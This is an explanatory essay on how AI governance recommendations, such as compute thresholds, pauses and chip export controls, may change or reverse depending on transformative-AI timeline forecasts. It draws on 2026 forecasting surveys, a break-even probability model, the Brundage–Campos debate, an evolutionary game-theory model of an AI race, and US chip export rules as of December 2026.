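# AI governance recommendations that reverse with the timeline assumed

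## What are AI timelines, and how far do forecasters disagree?

AI timelines are forecasts, mostly of when *transformative AI* will arrive, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work or change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Serious estimates run from 2027 to the next century. Governments, companies and campaigners argue over these forecasts because the case for many AI policies seems to depend on them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods for the American research organisation RAND, reports that in war games held in 2024, players' recommendations varied widely depending on how they defined advanced AI and how much time they thought they had.

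Many sources use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, instead. Sarma and colleagues apply it to systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to transformative AI in its economic sense. Others require AGI to match the best human experts in virtually every cognitive task, or to automate AI research. The wording alone can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

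"Short" and "long" also have no fixed meaning. As of late 2026, a short timeline means transformative AI arrives within about five years, by about 2031, and a long timeline means it is more than about fifteen years away. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, a short timeline meant ten to twenty years, an observation he takes from the policy researcher Helen Toner.

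### Capability, deployment and transformation

A laboratory may develop an AI capability long before firms use it, and firms may use it for years before it measurably affects wages or productivity. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to change society measurably. Computer scientists usually forecast the first and economists the last, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

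The length of the gaps is also disputed. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. The distinction matters for policy because a system that can break into computer networks is dangerous as soon as it exists, whereas schools and retraining schemes can adjust as the labour market changes.

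The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, adds two other end points: when AI has taken over AI research, and a "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome in practice. A government drafting a law has reason to care more about the date of the second than about any benchmark, though hardly anyone surveys experts on it.

### Forecasts in late 2026

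When Sarma and colleagues reviewed the forecasts in early 2026, forecasting platforms and models based on compute (the computing power used to train or run AI) had central estimates in the 2030s, while the expert survey's was 2047. Part of the gap was due to the survey's age, because the researchers had answered it in 2023, although it appeared in a journal in October 2025. Their estimate was already thirteen years earlier than the one in the previous survey.

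The gap remains in a newer survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It collected answers between 20 April and 11 May 2026 from a standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers, along with "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

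Those years leave out the 20% probability of no AGI this century. Including it lowers the chance of AGI by 2039 to roughly 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, and moves the date with even odds to the later 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine medians from two separate answers. The 2047 and 2050 dates come from different respondents using different definitions, so the difference doesn't show that forecasters have pushed back their timelines. Over the previous nine months, the panel that gave the 2050 date had raised its estimate of AI's impact by 2040.

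Forecasts have moved much more on Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the community's median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. By November 2026, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030, from some 1,900 forecasters. This question has a narrower target than the Forecasting Research Institute's. Its criteria include a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose the machine. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a small market, copies these criteria. Platforms need questions they can settle, and such questions tend to have criteria that are easier for an AI to meet, so these dates are probably too early.

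Other forecasts use models based on compute. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation would match the human brain's and projected when developers could afford it. Her median was around 2050. With newer figures for spending and algorithmic efficiency, the same kind of model gives about 2030. But estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and a modest change in one of them can move the forecast by decades.

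The most closely watched models of this family now come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. They model the feedback by which AI speeds up AI research, and their forecasts have moved in both directions. The group's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of faster growth in the "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that a model can finish at a given success rate. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and acknowledged a weakness in the method: it is unclear what time horizon would amount to an automated programmer,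 or whether any finite one would.

The largest shift of the year came next. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, a leading AI developer, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the findings: METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They use the term to mean, roughly, that a company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to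 automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

One visit to one company may be too little evidence to support a forecast. The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's own model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one the group now infers from METR's figures. The model may have been too slow, or the measurement may be too high, and a forecast that keeps only the model runs matching the measurement makes no allowance for the second possibility. The group did check its result against simpler extrapolations,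 most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but several of these also rely on Anthropic's data or its staff's reports.

Others changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. In September, before METR's findings came out, the computer scientist Bryson (2026) had rejected the idea of a sudden take-off altogether in *AI will not "launch" again (Intelligence Explosion II)*. She thinks that superintelligence, if the term is used at all, has been under way since the invention of writing, and that the pressing problems are political and economic.

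The shortest timelines used to come from the heads of AI laboratories. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, and in January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years. Companies that raise money on the promise of AGI have reason to say it is near, and their spending then looks like independent confirmation of the claim.

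Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, for example, experts expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3 hours and 24 minutes by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

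This is a good reason to distrust the slowest forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year. It is a weaker guide to when society will change, because a record on benchmarks reveals little about how fast firms reorganise. The benchmarks may also be becoming less reliable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR on 20 November that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they grow. Most forecasts of short timelines extrapolate from such measurements.

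### Why the disagreement persists

Definitions explain much of the spread, but Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, looking at the same data and using the same definition, reach very different conclusions. Some expect present methods to lead to AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s, given more compute and help from AI in the research. *AI 2027* is one such forecast. Others, like the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, think today's language models lack something essential, such as a model of the physical world or the ability to plan, and that supplying it will take new ideas. Their dates range from the 2030s to the 2050s and beyond.

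Economists who doubt a rapid transformation may accept either view of the technology. They argue that regulation, robotics, factory building and office habits will delay its effects until the 2040s or later. Evidence of faster AI research, like METR's, has little bearing on this argument, although it is directly relevant to the dispute over methods.

### A distribution rather than a date

Because of this spread, a timeline is best expressed as a probability distribution, which gives the chance that transformative AI will arrive by each year. Ord gives the example of Kokotajlo's forecast, as it stood earlier in 2026, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. The median was 2030, and the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. None of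 these numbers is enough to describe the forecast on its own, and confusing them can lead to misreporting. According to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which summarises a correction by the AI Futures Project, several newspapers compared the group's old most likely year with its new median and so reported a much bigger change than had occurred.

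Ord argues that nearly everyone should hold a broad distribution over AI timelines, because well-informed people disagree and anyone who settles on a narrow range must assume that those who disagree are almost certainly wrong. Most of the well-known forecasters have broad distributions themselves. Ord's own has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 years to 100 years, for AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. On those figures, short timelines get about 20% of the probability, long timelines get somewhat less than half, and a large share falls in between.

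Forecasters are not all equally good, and Todd's scores suggest giving less weight to those who expect slower progress. The range is also wide partly because it combines forecasts of different events. Accounting for both points makes the distribution narrower and earlier, as does METR's report, which came out after Ord wrote, but the date remains uncertain. Even the most aggressive forecast from Lifland and colleagues leaves at least a 35% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will not exist before 2028.

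Ord warns policymakers against two ways of misusing the uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible timeline suits them and plan as though it were true, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal because an 80% chance of no eruption makes that outcome credible too. The other is to wait for experts to agree, which may not happen until it is too late for anything but crude measures. Mowshowitz, who expects events much sooner, reaches a similar test, under which a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027.

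### Five policies at issue

Several policies recur in arguments about timelines. Compute thresholds place legal duties on any model trained with more than a set number of operations. A pause is a halt or deliberate slowdown in developing more capable models, whether laboratories choose it or governments impose it. Open weights are a model's trained parameters, released so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. The policy question is whether to encourage or restrict such releases. International agreements commit states to common limits on AI, usually with some way to check compliance.

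Chip export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to rival countries. The United States uses them mainly against China. Ord writes that their value may depend on AI timelines. He says the officials who drafted the controls knew China might respond by building its own chip industry but had shorter timelines in mind, and that by 2035 China would have had thirteen years to improve at making chips.

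## When does a recommendation really reverse, and what makes it do so?

Ord worries that chip export controls may help if transformative AI comes soon and backfire if it comes late. If he is right, this is a true reversal, because the same policy does net good on one timeline and net harm on another. Many arguments about timelines look like this one but establish less. They may show only that a policy worth having on every timeline matters more on some, or that there isn't enough time to carry out a good policy.

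### Reversal, priority and feasibility

The assumed timeline changes only the priority of writing a book about AI risk. In his essay for Forethought, Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from the first plan to have a real effect. He used to think there was no time left to write another, but now believes he gave that argument too much weight, since on his own forecast transformative AI will probably not arrive that soon. If it does arrive in three years, the book will be useless and its author will have lost the chance to do something quicker, but the book won't have hurt anyone.

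The timeline can change a recommendation by changing what is feasible, as it does for safety audits of AI companies. In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wants independent auditors to check companies' safety and security. He would like the audits to cover hundreds of companies and a full range of risks, but there aren't enough qualified auditors. He thinks there might have been enough by late 2026 if governments had created demand for audits in 2025. Now he would settle for auditing the top few dozen companies, or fewer, for a narrow set of risks. He still thinks wide coverage would be good, and it would presumably be possible with another ten years.

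More time can make a policy harder or easier. A government that can influence a handful of chip suppliers today may face many more in 2035. But Ord suggests that AI could have caused double-digit unemployment by then, and voters might accept regulation that no legislature would pass now.

One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine that a government adopts the policy and the other timeline turns out to be right. If the world is worse off than if the government had done nothing, the recommendation reverses. If the policy still does some good, but less than another use of the same money and attention, only its priority has changed. A measure that comes too late to help still uses money and attention, so strictly speaking its value is slightly negative. But it seems more useful to reserve "reversal" for policies that do substantial harm, because otherwise every expensive project with a deadline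 would qualify.

People can also agree that the timeline matters but disagree about whether a measure suits short timelines or long ones. More accurate forecasts would not settle that kind of dispute.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, a policy gains G if timelines are short and loses L if they are long. Let p be the probability of short timelines, and for the moment ignore everything in between, so that long timelines have probability 1 − p. The expected value of the policy is

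pG − (1 − p)L.

This is positive when p is greater than L/(G + L), which is the break-even probability.

With G = 10 and L = 5, the break-even probability is 5/15, or one third. Someone who puts p at 0.2 expects 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 and should oppose the policy. Someone who puts it at 0.5 expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and should support it, even though they both agree about what the policy would do in each future. Forecasters do differ by this much. Ord's probability for the next five years is about 0.2, while Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 implies a little over 0.5 by 2031, although they define the event differently.

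The formula also shows when different forecasts lead to the same recommendation. If G is 100 instead of 10, because short timelines would bring a catastrophe that the policy might prevent, the break-even probability drops below 5%. Ord and Kokotajlo would then both support the policy, and anyone who opposed it would probably be disputing the value of G. Sarma and colleagues note that two decision-makers who accept identical forecasts may still reach different conclusions, for example because they weigh security against innovation differently.

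L is often harder to estimate than G. Sarma and colleagues list some harms of regulating too early, including compliance burdens that favour large incumbents, barriers to open-source development and research that nobody starts. No one can count the innovations that a rule prevented, so these harms are easy to leave out of L, which makes the break-even probability look lower than it is. An analyst can also push that probability towards zero by imagining a terrible enough catastrophe, and Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any amount of precaution.

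Leaving out the middle of the distribution can change the answer too. Suppose someone with forecasts like Ord's gives 20% to short timelines and, say, 45% to long ones and 35% to the years in between. With the same payoffs at the two ends, the policy is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.45 × 5 = −0.25, plus 0.35 times its value on a middling timeline. Even a small value of 1 there makes the total positive, at 0.1. So a person whose p is only 0.2 may reasonably support a policy with a break-even probability of one third, because the simple formula counts every timeline that isn't short as long. Arguments that compare 2028 with 2045 and skip the 2030s can contain this mistake.

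The better choice between two policies can change at a threshold in p without either policy reversing. Suppose one policy is worth 10 on short timelines and 2 on long ones, while a rival for the same budget is worth 3 and 6. The first is better when p exceeds 4/11, or about 36%, but neither does harm on either timeline. A planner who chooses wrongly misses some benefit, and one with a bigger budget could fund both.

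### What changes the sign

The simplest mechanism is a downside that accumulates. Suppose a restriction is worth 12 if it is in force when transformative AI arrives, but its downsides subtract 1 for every year until then. Its net value is 10 if AI arrives after two years and −5 if it arrives after 17. These are the G and L of the earlier example. The sign changes at year 12, even though the restriction works just as well at the end as at the start.

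A policy usually becomes less effective over time because the advantages it relies on tend to shrink as others enter the field. It may rely on there being few companies to persuade, or on a technology that only one country can make. If the benefit in the example also falls by 1 a year, the policy breaks even at year 6 instead of year 12. This decline can't make a policy with no downsides harmful, since the benefit only falls to zero, but it leaves less benefit to outweigh any downsides.

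A policy can also fail because of its lead time, the delay between deciding on a measure and its taking effect, if AI arrives too soon. Suppose the original restriction takes three years to come into force but its downsides start immediately. It is a small waste if AI arrives in year 2, worth having if AI arrives between years 3 and 12, and harmful if AI arrives later. The recommendation can therefore reverse twice as the assumed arrival date moves later, which people will miss if they ask only whether the policy suits short or long timelines. Slow measures can still be worth pursuing when the date is uncertain. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said governments should hedge against early AI and also build institutions and treaties that may take many years.

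The benefit of a restriction can turn negative if the rival adapts. The restriction first deprives the rival of something, then gives it a reason to make its own, and if the rival succeeds, it may end up stronger than if nobody had restricted it. How long this takes matters more than whether it happens. If the critical period comes in three years, the prospect of the rival catching up in fifteen is not an objection to the policy.

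The last mechanism is that people learn more over time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that longer timelines give people more time to understand the problem better and gather resources before the critical period. If transformative AI is twenty years away, a detailed law passed now may govern the wrong technology, and its supporters may have used political capital that would have been more useful in 2040. If it is two years away, there won't be time to write a better-informed law, so the choice is between a flawed law and none. This is one half of the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early and hard to control late. But waiting is only useful if people learn something in the meantime, and it matters less if a bad law would be easy to repeal, since the harm wouldn't last.

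Lead time and shrinking leverage therefore mostly affect which policies are feasible or which should come first. When a recommendation truly reverses, the cause is probably drawbacks that grow over time, a rival that gains from the policy, or an early mistake that is hard to undo.

### Brundage and Campos on how much timelines matter

In 2022, while still at OpenAI, Brundage argued that people who worried about AI were spending too much effort on timelines. He accepted that one year and a hundred years would call for different actions, but he thought the right actions were mostly the same within a more reasonable range. Developers needed better norms about what to publish and more rigorous risk assessment, companies and governments needed competent staff, and serious regulation needed to get started. Each had more than one justification. For instance, managing the risks of existing systems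 was useful in itself and gave people practice for the more dangerous systems to come.

He also doubted that forecasts helped much. He and his colleagues had been confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images between 2020 and 2022. They were right, but this had not prepared them very well. They still had to study each system when it appeared and persuade people who had paid no attention to the predictions.

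One reply was that a forecast can affect the size of an investment even when it doesn't affect the direction. If a project is useful only if AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of that doubles the amount worth spending. A technology that needs thirty years to take effect loses more than half its importance if the median date for AGI is twenty years away. Brundage conceded that funding a preferred AI laboratory might depend on timelines in this way. These are all changes of priority, so his claim about the direction of policy mostly stands.

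Siméon Campos, who works on AI governance, disagreed with Brundage more directly. He thought a difference of more than a couple of years was enough to change what one should do. He compared a world where AGI arrives before 2030, then five to ten years away, with one where it arrives in fifteen to twenty years or later. If AGI arrived before 2030, he gave an 85% probability that an organisation already trying to build it would be the one to succeed, and he thought fewer than fifteen companies were in contention. He was 70% confident that national policy would not have strong positive effects by then, such as forcing laboratories to isolate their most advanced models during training, because campaigners must first shift public opinion, which takes years. After 2030, he expected more companies in the race (90%), more suppliers of compute (90%) and governments building AGI themselves (80%), and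 he thought China was more likely to lead than in the earlier period (85%).

His recommendations followed from this picture.

| Recommendation | More promising if AGI comes | Campos's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Promote a security mindset in the companies now developing AI | before 2030 | 85% |
| Aim outreach at senior researchers and highly motivated young people | before 2030 | 80% |
| Be wary of large-scale coordination efforts | before 2030 | 80% |
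| Focus on corporate governance | before 2030 | 75% |
| Avoid publicising the risks of AGI | before 2030 | 60% |
| Build up the community of people working on AI safety in general | after 2030 | 90% |
| Build an AI safety community in China | after 2030 | 80% |
| Coordinate with national governments | after 2030 | 65% |

The 90% for community building is Campos's confidence that it is *more* promising on the later timeline than on the earlier one, not the probability that it will work. He says that it is promising on short timelines too. Because the percentages compare timelines, almost everything in the table is a claim about priority, with some feasibility mixed in, as in the advice about large-scale coordination.

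The advice on publicity comes closest to a reversal. Campos feared that warning people about AGI would also advertise its power and bring governments into the race sooner. On longer timelines, governments would find out anyway, so it would be better if they also heard about the dangers. By this argument, the same campaign could do harm on short timelines and good on longer ones. Campos was least sure of this recommendation, and he limited it to a time when governments knew little about AGI, which is no longer the case.

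A reader objected that Campos compared single dates instead of distributions, and that moving a distribution's median by two years changes the probability that AGI arrives by any given year by only a few percentage points. Campos agreed that large funders should plan for the whole distribution, but thought individuals and small organisations couldn't, and would do better to pick a date by which to have solved their part of the problem. He also argued that short timelines justify riskier strategies. A separate objection was that this favours gambles that look good only to people overconfident about the date.

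The break-even formula partly supports both Brundage and the reader. Moving p from 0.30 to 0.33 matters only to someone whose break-even probability lies between the two. A move from 0.2 to 0.5, like the gap between Ord and Kokotajlo, crosses many more break-even probabilities. Campos's case is therefore stronger when comparing people who disagree deeply than when one person's estimate has moved by a couple of years.

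In October 2024, Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he had come to value forecasting more, because most policymakers won't act unless they see a situation as urgent. A forecast could then be worth making even if it didn't change which policies are good, since it might get them adopted. He did not withdraw his earlier claim that many of those policies are fairly independent of the exact date.

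Brundage's practical advice did become more sensitive to timelines. That December, in *Time's Up for AI Policy*, he urged people to do what they could immediately or within a few months, and not to plan for an impact several years away. He wanted comprehensive regulation in the United States by the end of 2025. When 2025 ended without it, he started deciding what to give up. This is hard to reconcile with his 2022 position that actions are mostly insensitive to timelines, unless that position is about which policies are good and not which to attempt first. Read that way, it holds up fairly well. None of the basic measures on his list becomes harmful if AGI is late, though Campos was right that a shorter timeline changes their order and makes some unachievable.

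### A formal model of the AI race

Neither of them offered a model in which a policy switches between helpful and harmful. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) does, using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players copy those who do well. A later version appeared under the full title *To Regulate or Not: A Social Dynamics Analysis of an Idealised AI Race*.

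The players are teams, which could be companies or countries, racing for "AI supremacy" in some field. A team that works safely needs W rounds to finish. In each round the teams share a small benefit b in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize B, which teams split if they finish together. A safe team loses c in every round. An unsafe team avoids this loss and moves s times as fast, but runs a risk r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. With some probability, monitors also catch an unsafe team, which then earns nothing in that round. Some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they begin safely and then copy their opponent's previous move. In the main examples B is 10,000, b is 4, c is 1 and s is 1.5.

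In a short race the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two safe teams each get half of the prize B after W rounds, an average of B/2W per round. Two unsafe teams finish s times as fast, so they each average sB/2W, multiplied by 1 − r to account for the chance of disaster, r. Safety is better for the group when s(1 − r) < 1, which means r > 1 − 1/s. If s is 1.5, the risk must be above 33%.

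The behaviour that is best for the group doesn't always spread. A single unsafe team racing against a safe one takes the whole prize, so safe behaviour takes over only when r exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Han and colleagues recommend restraint when r is between 33% and 78%, because everyone would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads instead. Above 78% the teams are careful anyway, and below 33% a safety rule would lower the average payoff. With five teams instead of two, the upper limit rises to 94%, because at least one team is more likely to be unsafe.

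In a long race, the prize is too distant to matter much, so the teams' payoffs come mainly from what they earn each round. Two safe teams each earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 per round. Without monitoring, two unsafe teams each earn 2(1 − r), where r is the risk, so safety is better for the group only if r exceeds 50%.

At a risk of 40%, a rule that made everyone work safely would help in the short race and do harm in the long one. In the short race, a population of unsafe teams does 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 times as well as a population of safe ones. In the long race, unsafe teams earn 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 per round, against 1 for safe teams. Only the length of the race has changed, and this is a true reversal in the sense defined above.

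Han and colleagues even argue that regulators should encourage risk-taking in some long races. Suppose the risk of disaster is 10% and monitors catch unsafe work half the time. When a safe team faces an unsafe one, the safe team earns 1.8 per round on average and the unsafe team about 1.1, so safe behaviour spreads. But each team would earn about 1.35 if all were unsafe, compared with 1 if all were safe. Monitoring has therefore made the teams more cautious than is good for them, and a regulator could raise the average payoff by monitoring less.

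They find a similar gap at moderate risk with little monitoring, but that result depends on a questionable choice in the payoff formulas, which exempt conditionally safe teams from the risk of disaster after they switch to unsafe work. The paper describes that risk as growing with the share of unsafe rounds. If these teams did bear the risk, the gap would close in the case with no monitoring. The reversal at a risk of 40% would remain, because it comes from comparing only teams that are always safe with teams that are always unsafe.

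A more serious difficulty is that the direction of the reversal depends on the model's parameter values. Safety work slows a team down in a short race and reduces its income in a long one. In the main examples it takes up half of a team's income, which is so expensive that the long race favours taking risks. If it took up a tenth, safety would be worthwhile in an unmonitored long race at any risk above 10%, rather than above 50%. At a risk of 20%, a safety rule would then help in the long race and do harm in the short one, the opposite of the paper's headline result. The model is good evidence that the length of a race can change whether a policy helps or harms, but it doesn't establish that short timelines favour regulation and long ones favour leaving developers alone.

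The model is also far from actual AI policy. W counts rounds of development, not years, so many small steps in rapid succession would count as a long race. The model measures welfare as the teams' average payoff. In an extension, a disaster also hurts the other teams, but the model still leaves out harm to the public, which is the main reason governments regulate dangerous technology. If disasters also killed bystanders, the case for encouraging risk would be much weaker. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they treat AGI as the prize in a single race, though it would probably need the results of several. They also acknowledge ignoring the possibility that unsafe work could delay the finish, for instance by damaging trust in AI.

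To apply the model, a regulator would need to know the risk of disaster and the gain from cutting corners, as well as the length of the race. In *Evolutionary game theory*, a short review of this work, Han (2023) concedes that such data are usually missing early in a technology's development. He and his colleagues tested the alternative of punishing every team that takes risks, and found that it stifled useful innovation whenever the gain from speed outweighed the danger. They got better results by letting teams choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement and punishing only those that signed and then broke it. Han argues that this avoids over-regulation, provided that companies can decline to sign without penalty.

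## Do chip export controls help only if transformative AI comes soon?

Ord's worry about chip export controls follows the usual argument that they preserve the American lead if transformative AI comes soon, but if it comes late, they give China the reason and the time to build its own chip industry. On long timelines, the controls also deprive American companies of a large market.

A ban on exporting chips to China encourages it to make its own, while a ban on exporting chipmaking equipment, especially the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, makes that harder. People often argue about the two bans together despite this difference.

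### Control, diffusion and leverage

In late 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, used dozens of interviews with officials, companies and researchers to describe the debate over where the United States should sell its AI technology. It sorted the answers into strategies of control, diffusion and leverage.

People who favour control would keep the best chips, the largest data centres and the weights of leading models within the United States and a small group of allies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in a June 2024 memo. He thought AI might produce new weapons and explosive economic growth within a few years, so a data centre in a half-friendly country would be a strategic asset that its host could spy on or seize. Supporters of control also argue that a race among three or four competitors leaves each less room for safety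 testing than a race between two. They accept that the American lead in chips is temporary but think it is worth having, and some would use it to slow down.

People who favour diffusion want to sell American technology widely and quickly. They expect customers who can't buy American chips to buy Chinese ones eventually, and they point to American controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped foreign space industries grow. Many of them work for companies that would profit from the sales. People who favour leverage would sell in return for concessions, such as stricter security or a break with the Chinese company Huawei. Their time is limited too, because this bargaining power shrinks as Chinese production grows.

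Carnegie names timing as a key assumption that often divides supporters of control from supporters of diffusion. Supporters of control tend to expect sudden breakthroughs soon, so even briefly delaying a rival may matter a lot. Supporters of diffusion are more likely to expect AI to spread through economies and armies over decades.

However, the interviews mostly concerned sales to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Some supporters of diffusion also accept limited controls on hardware while opposing nearly all controls on software. So Carnegie's map is good evidence that timelines affect people's views on AI exports in general, but weaker evidence that the case for withholding chips from China depends on timelines.

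### What slow adoption implies

Much of the theory behind the diffusion camp comes from political science. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) studied how electricity changed military strength and applied the lessons to AI. Economists call both general-purpose technologies because they keep improving, have many uses, and depend on changes in other technologies for most of their benefits. A factory that only replaced its steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor.

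Armed forces took many decades to adopt electricity, and those that could draw on a strong civilian electrical industry gained the most. In 1904, the Russian military became the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat. But Russia's electricity production per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and its armed forces could not take full advantage of the technology.

Supporters of diffusion conclude that it matters little who gets a breakthrough first, and that restricting exports is therefore useless or even harmful. They cite Britain's attempt to keep its textile machinery secret during the Industrial Revolution, which mainly shrank the market for British manufacturers and gave other countries an advantage.

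This conclusion goes further than the theory. Ding and Dafoe don't think countries that start behind will inevitably catch up. They think slow adoption favours whichever country has the stronger industrial base, which for AI presumably includes chips. Their theory implies that export controls could have a large effect on the balance of power if they kept Chinese industry short of chips for twenty years. But the controls would backfire badly if they led China to build a better chip industry than it would otherwise have had. The theory gives a reason to care about chips on long timelines, but doesn't show whether controls would help or harm.

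### The rules in December 2026

American policy has been less consistent than either side assumes. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, date the decisive shift to October 2022, when the United States moved from restricting particular companies to restricting the chips and equipment behind advanced AI. The United States tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed weaker versions that it could still sell to China, including the H800 and later the H20. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

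The government then began to license a more powerful chip, the H200, case by case. Nvidia and its competitor AMD applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and officials approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that those approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and are marked "Approved, not shipped" in the records.

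Few of the H200s seem to have arrived. In July a senior official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The Chinese government was part of the reason. In August James reported that it had approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, but required each company to keep most of its American-licensed allowance outside mainland China (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By December Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed H200s. Some chips reach China illegally. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were bringing in computers containing them (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

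Chinese companies have also been able to rent chips in other countries. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need one for most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, countries from which officials fear chips will be diverted. The same rule formally repealed most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

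Congress may soon go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, though none had become law by 4 December. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track advanced chips after they leave the United States. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, including machines from the Dutch company ASML, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

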